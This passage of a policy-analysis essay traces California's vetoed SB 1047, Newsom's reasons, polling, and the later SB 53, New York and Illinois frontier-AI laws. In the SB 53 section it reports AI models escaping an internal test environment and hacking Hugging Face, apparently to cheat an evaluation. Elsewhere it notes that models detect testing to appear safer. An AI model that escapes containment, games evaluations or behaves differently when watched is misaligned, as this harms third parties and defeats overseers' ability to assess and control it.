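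The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. So the result shows what someone might be able to do after removing a model's safeguards or stealing its weights, both of which SB 1047 would have required developers to consider. It doesn't show that a criminal could use the public version to do the same to a real company.

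These results also show how risky a delay for study can be. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the faster rate, models at the end of a two-year study could handle tasks about 34 times as long as those at the start.

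Lofgren's claim that there was little evidence is therefore out of date, at least for cyberattacks, although these measurements show what models can do, not disasters they have caused. Her point about standards has held up better, because evaluators still build their own tests. There are now many more of these tests, and the AI Security Institute alone studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the company's "medium" challenges and 39% of its "hard" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which may make them look safer than they are.

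Developers have had to make decisions with these imperfect tests. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI sets its "Critical" cyber threshold partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but doesn't specify how many. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that level from early tests of Astra, it tested its safeguards and security controls further. Neither company waited for an agreed standard or proof of danger, and a legal duty of reasonable care wouldn't have required them to have either.

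## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and do his reasons hold?

In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047's thresholds and its neglect of how people used models, and he argued that it rested on too little evidence about where AI was heading. His complaint about the thresholds was partly right, but it was a better reason to widen the bill than to reject it. Unlike most of the bill's opponents, he thought that California could regulate these dangers and that developers had to adopt safety protocols.

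### Where Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and the consequences for "bad actors" had to be severe, clear and enforceable. "Bad actors" might mean careless developers, which is close to SB 1047's approach, or only the criminals who misuse their models, which is close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted.

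Newsom also rejected the views that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. NetChoice and its allies had called the harms theoretical, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had argued that national security risks were the federal government's responsibility. Newsom vetoed the bill, as they wanted, but rejected the main argument of each. Representative Zoe Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" (House Science Committee Democrats), a position Newsom had just declined to accept.

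### Is size a poor proxy for danger?

Newsom described a choice between a threshold based on cost and computation and one based on a system's "actual risks". SB 1047 used both. Cost and computation determined which developers had to look for dangers, and the results determined what they had to do next. Suppose two companies each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and only one model was any good at designing pathogens. Both companies would have had to write a protocol and run tests, but only the company with that model might have had to hold it back.

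A law can't easily use risk to decide which models to cover, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. If a model became subject to the law only after failing a test, its developer would have had no duty to protect it from theft during training. A law can use compute instead, because developers can estimate it before training begins.

Still, Newsom had good grounds for distrusting compute as a measure of risk. Suppose it takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, and better methods halve that figure within a year. Another developer could then reach the same capability with 6 × 10^25 operations, and SB 1047 would not cover its model. The state could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after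 a user asks a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of both trends.

### Are smaller models as dangerous?

Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models" might become as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more so, and that SB 1047 could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He could well be right about the models. A fairly small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a virus more than a huge chatbot would. But the veto did nothing about small models, and it blocked the proposed rules for large ones. The remedy for the gap he described is to extend the rules to smaller models too.

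Newsom's worry about false security would be justified if passing SB 1047 would have made people less careful about risks the bill didn't cover. For example, legislators might have considered the subject closed and never addressed small models. Laws do sometimes have this effect, but Newsom gave no evidence that this one would.

A law that met Newsom's objection would have covered more companies, but the industry opponents wanted it to cover fewer. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill would burden start-ups, and NetChoice and its allies complained that it was unclear which models the bill covered. Lofgren and Eshoo were a partial exception, because they feared that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator. They wanted ways for small firms to "safely comply with the same requirements".

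In the same passage, Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but a broader law would presumably curtail it more. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that the governor thought the bill too narrow. If he did, he could have signed it and asked for a second bill on smaller models, or sought amendments over the summer. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own during the legislative process.

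### Should the law look at where a system is used?

Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. For many harms, these are the right criteria. The same model might write birthday poems for one business and assess loan applications for another, and only the lender can use it to discriminate against borrowers. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground.

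This approach works badly for most of the harms in SB 1047. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus may be a private individual using an ordinary consumer app. There is then no hospital or bank for a regulator to inspect, and the regulator can't expect the user to file a risk assessment. Thieves who steal a model's weights can use them for anything. In these cases the developer is in the best position to reduce the danger beforehand, by testing the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights.

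Where a model is used matters more when the model causes damage while acting with little human oversight, one of the bill's four kinds of critical harm. A model that controls a dam can do far more damage by mistake than one that sorts email. Newsom had already ordered state agencies to study AI's risks to critical infrastructure. Rules for the operators of dams and power stations would have been a useful addition to SB 1047, but not a replacement for it, because an attacker can reach a power station from outside.

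Newsom also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". That was misleading, because the duties concerned the model, not each use of it. A company that built a recipe app on someone else's covered model would have had no duties under the bill. His objection would have been stronger for a very expensive model that had no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, such as one that only generates cartoons, because its developer would still have had to write a protocol and pay for an audit every year.

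### Did the state need a trajectory analysis first?

Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define "trajectory analysis", but he presumably meant a forecast, based on measurements, of what models would be able to do and when. A legislature could use such a forecast to set thresholds and decide how soon rules should take effect.

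Newsom appointed experts to do further research when he announced the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). That is more than most people who asked for further research did, and it counts in his favour by the tests above for deflective appeals. He also said that binding rules should follow, but did not specify which ones.

But legislators don't need a forecast before passing a law if officials can adjust it later. Newsom said a framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", and SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute thresholds and its guidance every year. The industry groups that signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected to the state's power to revise definitions, which was the feature closest to what he asked for.

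*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an essay on the website of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, defended Newsom's reasoning, arguing that the bill would have required "security theater" against speculative risks while federal agencies were working from evidence. If the required tests were useless, that would be a reason to reject the bill, but several large developers already relied on tests of this kind to decide what to release.

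### What Newsom said before the veto

On 17 September, Newsom discussed the bill on stage at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. His main worries were its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He said he couldn't "solve for everything" and had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones.

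Newsom also wanted to protect California's lead in AI. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). However, TechCrunch reported that he hinted people had exaggerated how quickly SB 1047 would disrupt the industry. He seemed more concerned about the damage several bad bills could do over a few years.

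Newsom didn't mention open models in his veto message twelve days later. He is unlikely to have stopped caring about them, so the message probably leaves out one of his real reasons. This is a pity, because the bill's effect on open models was one of the better arguments against it, and would have been more useful to Wiener than a complaint that the bill covered too few models.

### Politicians, lobbyists and donors

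Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. Lofgren organised the letter, and her co-signers were Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Lou Correa, Nanette Barragán, Scott Peters, Ami Bera and Tony Cárdenas. They argued that developers couldn't completely control what people did with their products, and that certifying outcomes might require violating users' privacy, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

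Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" the next day. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) also quotes her calling it "more harmful than helpful". The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Politico suggested that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who might one day run against her daughter for her seat. Pelosi denied this, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener's, also opposed the bill.

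Four of the bill's opponents had financial ties to the AI industry. The American Prospect found that leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees had donated more than $2.7 million to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna over the three politicians' careers. Google and its employees gave nearly $1 million of that. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million of stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These ties are weak evidence of why the four opposed this bill. Lofgren and Eshoo had each spent about three decades in Congress representing parts of Silicon Valley, where a large share of the voters work for technology companies.

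Newsom had personal and financial ties to the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Salesforce head Marc Benioff, who interviewed Newsom on 17 September, is godfather to the governor's oldest child. It also reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall vote, and that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024. That total covered dozens of policies, so it doesn't show what they spent against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, to press for a veto, and Y Combinator hired another lobbyist with ties to the governor.

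Supporters lobbied Newsom too. Hollywood actors and directors wrote to him, and over 4,000 people called his office in September, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum.

All of this shows that people pressured Newsom, but not that they changed his mind. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* infers that they did, based on the donors and lobbyists involved. The best evidence for that view comes from Newsom, who told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was", but didn't say who that was. He didn't always side with the industry, though. In the same year he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of NetChoice and another technology association.

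The wording of the veto message may also reflect Lofgren's influence. In her August letter to Wiener, she supported AI governance to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" (House Science Committee Democrats). Newsom used the same seven words about the federal AI Safety Institute's work. His staff may have taken the phrase from her, or both may have taken it from someone else.

### What did the polls show?

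Both sides also claimed public support. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 46% of likely voters opposed the bill, while polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, repeatedly found large majorities in favour.

The difference came mostly from the questions. The chamber's poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), first told people that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. It then told them that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" risk tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that such laws might drive companies away. It gave no argument for the bill. The claim about start-ups was false, so the poll measured opposition to a bill that differed from SB 1047.

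AIPI's own questions were fairer but not perfect. Its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions, which sounds hard to oppose. It included the opponents' view that the bill would harm innovation and create red tape, but it also had them accuse supporters of "fear mongering" (AIPI), which may have made the opponents seem less reasonable.

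AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording of the main question, which mentions the audits, the new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and includes the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. The September poll is the best of the polls because someone on each side approved the wording. The table also includes AIPI's early August survey, from its *Poll*.

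| Poll | Date in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the chamber | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

Not all of the 62% support in the September poll was firm. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, including Pelosi, 48% sided with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics. Most voters had probably thought little about SB 1047 before hearing it described.

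The polls' results on whether California should regulate AI at all are compatible, because a voter can prefer a federal law and still want a state law when there isn't one. That was also Newsom's stated position. Rosenblatt found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation.

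A year later, Carnegie California (2025), which had not sponsored SB 1047, surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and found support for requiring AI companies to test their most advanced systems and produce detailed plans for preventing harm. By then, respondents weren't judging a particular bill.

### What did Newsom's experts find?

Newsom asked Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford to lead his expert group, which became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had criticised SB 1047 and had an AI start-up, so any bias would have been expected to favour the veto. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, on 17 June.

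They partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They concluded that a law shouldn't rely on training compute alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and because better methods quickly make any figure outdated. But they thought compute could serve as an easy first filter for finding developers that need closer scrutiny, which is roughly how SB 1047 used it. They also warned that dollar costs are hard to compare between developers, a criticism that applies to the bill's $100 million threshold.

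Their report advised legislators to choose a threshold that fits the harm they want to prevent. The threshold could be based on test results for misuse of dangerous capabilities, and on how many people use the model and for what for widespread social disruption. So Newsom's emphasis on use suits the second kind of harm, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with the first. The report also acknowledges that nobody had settled which tests were trustworthy enough.

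The European Union's AI Act can cover small but dangerous models. It uses a compute threshold by default, but regulators can also consider a model's test results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. A similar amendment to SB 1047 would have answered much of Newsom's complaint about size.

The report mostly supports the bill on transparency. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. They called for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, and SB 1047 contained a version of each. They also favoured protection for whistleblowers, and suggested that it might cover reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no law, as the bill's did. SB 1047 lacked one of their main proposals,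 a legal safe harbour for independent researchers who test models without a company's permission.

Besides their comparison with nuclear weapons, Bommasani and colleagues used the early internet as a warning against waiting for harm. Researchers had pointed out its security weaknesses years before 1988, when a student released a program that copied itself onto 5–10% of connected computers within a day. Officials mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove easily. This history supports acting early more than it supports any particular rule, but it counts against Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks.

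The group didn't produce the kind of forecast that Newsom's message seemed to require. It reported that the compute used for the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, but that experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. It still recommended several safeguards. If the evidence was enough to justify requiring disclosure in June 2025, the lack of a settled forecast wasn't a good reason to reject SB 1047's disclosure rules nine months earlier.

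The report helps much less in judging the rest of the veto, because it didn't assess the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk or its penalties for developers. Newsom could fairly say that the report's support for disclosure didn't commit him to either the ban or the penalties. He had less reason to keep objecting to compute thresholds, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that again used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

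## Did developers support the narrower state laws that followed?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly to its liability provisions, vague standards and new regulator. California's SB 53 had none of these, yet Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it became law, and later backed similar laws in New York and Illinois. Between those two endorsements, it testified for an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

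### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The bill kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million cost threshold with a revenue threshold, so only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the full set of duties.

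Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Had the law applied then, it would have prohibited that delay, assuming the model was over the compute threshold.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these documents. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but that approach can be weak. SB 53 does not ban risky releases, require audits or the ability to shut a model down, or create new liability for catastrophes.

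The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Unlike SB 1047's penalties, these don't depend on harm or an imminent threat. They are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

SB 53 is close to half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It lets the state punish developers that have no safety plan, ignore their plan or lie about it, but it doesn't make them share liability if a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe. Amodei had warned Newsom in August 2024 that a law requiring only transparency would do little to stop companies from adopting very weak practices.

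The table compares SB 1047 with the three state laws that followed. The New York column shows the RAISE Act after its amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for full duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety plan | Yes, and a court could find it inadequate | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
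| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who handle catastrophic risk | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

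### Who supported SB 53?

The September analysis lists Anthropic in support of SB 53 and no other frontier developer on either side. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, competition would increasingly tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. It contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That was unfair to SB 1047, which had let developers write their own tests.

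The trade associations softened their opposition a little. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce said SB 1047 was beyond repair. On SB 53, the chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet registered as "oppose unless amended" and thanked Wiener for his changes. Other associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53 outright. Some may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

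The July version of the bill required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, the legislature had amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns, dropping the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower rules.

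The chamber and its allies still had objections, and the text answered several of them:

- They complained of a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. That figure was the maximum, and the penalty had to reflect how serious the violation was.
- They said a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The bill let it file an amended report later.
- They said the bill ignored small developers with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Smaller developers of frontier models did have some duties, including incident reports. DeepSeek's models had used far less compute than 10^26 operations, so removing the revenue threshold wouldn't have covered them.

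The last objection had some support from Newsom's experts, who had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. But it seemed inconsistent with the industry's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 would burden start-ups.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53 by name. The letter asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

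OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, so the proposal would have exempted OpenAI from the start.

The European half of the proposal was reasonable, because the code contains many of the same requirements as SB 53 and European regulators can enforce the law behind it. The federal half was much weaker, because testing agreements are voluntary, companies can withdraw from them, and they don't require a company to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers. Since either route would have been enough, a developer could have satisfied a binding state law by signing a voluntary agreement.

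SB 53 adopted a stricter version of the idea. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also says the company once opposed it, though its history of the bill mentions only that OpenAI did not support it until Newsom had signed. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. That is technically consistent with the committee's records, but OpenAI was not neutral about the bill's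 duties, because it asked for an exemption from them.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had not registered their own positions on SB 53 before it was signed. Google and Meta were members of the trade group CCIA, which had wanted further changes to the bill. After the signing, Meta called SB 53 a positive step.

### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode, formerly Encode Justice, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk.

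Calvin made it public that October. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accepted that OpenAI might reasonably ask Encode whether Musk funded it, and said Musk did not. But he believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext for the other demands, to intimidate critics while they were working on a bill.

Kwon replied that Encode had entered the dispute itself by filing a brief supporting Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor, and that subpoenas were a routine way to find out. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair didn't "seem great".

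Kwon's explanation accounts well enough for the subpoenas' questions about Musk and money, but much less well for their demand for messages with legislators about SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. The subpoenas don't prove that OpenAI was trying to stop the bill. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to respond to one, so the effect on critics could be the same whatever the motive.

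### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiations by proposing a replacement text nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In her approval message, Hochul said the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity"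 (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

Industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This was the 2024 argument against a patchwork of state laws. It is a fair argument, but it isn't a reason to choose the weaker of two laws, since California could equally have moved its law towards New York's. Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, welcomed the act once Hochul had brought it into line with SB 53.

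IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the act. By then, supporting it required very little of them, because both companies were about to have nearly the same duties in California. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing a political fund that had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state Assembly. Brockman gave as an individual, so this is better evidence of his own views than of OpenAI's.

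### A liability shield in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over two competing Illinois bills on liability, the issue that had mattered most in 2024. SB 3444 would have protected a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

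SB 3444 would have removed the ordinary duty to pay for damage caused by carelessness, but only for catastrophes. As a result, a developer whose carelessness led to a cyberattack could have owed the full amount if the damage was $900 million, but nothing if it was $1.1 billion.

OpenAI supported the bill in April, and a spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All" was an exaggeration, since reckless developers would still have been liable. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had wanted SB 1047 to go further on liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because, he said, developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

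In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints the statement.

Her explanation is hard to accept in full. SB 3444 had no way to enforce its safety-plan requirement, so the shield was by far its most important provision. A company that disliked the shield had little reason to support the rest. OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing its support, but it did so after a month of criticism.

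### Audits return

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit. The audit begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislature had postponed the deadline from 2027 in a set of amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI, according to Capitol Wolf.

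The trade associations opposed the audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker on NetChoice's behalf to veto the bill or at least strike the audit, arguing that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA made the same case three days later in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). The two letters share several nearly identical sentences, so they count as one argument rather than two independent judgements.

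CCIA does better than most opponents of SB 1047 on the tests for deflective appeals. It named four things Illinois should find out first:

- whether qualified auditors exist
- what standards they would use
- how to keep their work consistent
- whether the state should license them.

It also pointed to Virginia, which had ordered a study of similar questions. But it didn't say it would accept mandatory audits if the answers were favourable.

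The auditor's job is also narrower than the argument implies. The SB 315 audit checks whether a company complied with the law and followed its own framework. If the framework promises a certain test before release, the auditor can check for records of that test without knowing whether it is the best one available. Scott Wisor of Secure AI saw this as the law's main limitation, because a company can follow its framework and still release something dangerous (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

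Bos also warned that start-ups would suffer disproportionately, but the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

California has its own measures on who should check AI systems. As first proposed in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence, which partly addresses CCIA's concern. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models, and originally offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That is better for the public than SB 3444, because developers would at least have had to satisfy an outsider before getting any protection.

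Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply when NBC News asked them about SB 315 (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*). This is little evidence of what they thought of the bill.

### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported in December.

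The first prominent dispute came in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise, but SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to settle it.

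A more serious gap in SB 53 appeared in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar escapes. According to The Next Web, none of these incidents triggered the law's reporting duty.

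The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt. The July 2025 draft also included financial or property damage, which might have covered Hugging Face's losses, but the legislature removed that provision when it narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

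On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that the models might break into other companies' systems, and to improve security throughout development. Calvin welcomed the request, since many policymakers hadn't grasped that a model could be dangerous before release, but he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

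Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs. That objection is weaker while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The timing is a better reason for caution, because OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when an amendment had little chance of passing that year.

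### Do companies support a law once it costs them little?

The low cost of complying explains much of this support. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it already did, and OpenAI backed New York's act only after Hochul had reduced it to something close to a law OpenAI already had to follow. Liability could cost developers far more than any of these laws. For example, a developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million a year, ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation. OpenAI briefly supported a bill that would have reduced what it might owe in liability.

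OpenAI, Google and Meta withheld support from SB 53 in 2025, even though they already published safety frameworks and the law would have added little to their work. Cost therefore doesn't explain their position, but they may have feared that the law would lead to stricter rules. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, and Illinois added audits to the same template within ten months. A company with that concern could reasonably resist a law that added little to its work, but its real objection would be to state regulation itself, or to where it might lead, rather than to the duties in the bill.

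Low cost also does not fully explain the endorsements of SB 315. The audit was a new expense and gave outsiders access to internal records, and both companies could have let the trade associations oppose it for them. OpenAI's request in August also went beyond existing law. The company said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, it had already begun paying for them, and a legal duty would make its competitors pay too.

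## Did the companies that asked for federal rules work for them?

One of them, OpenAI, eventually did. In September 2026, two years after telling Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, it endorsed a House bill that would require independent audits. Until then, the large developers that had opposed SB 1047 put more visible effort into stopping state laws than into passing a federal one. Anthropic fought the campaign against state laws and later asked Congress for far stricter rules, but it has publicly offered only principles rather than a bill.

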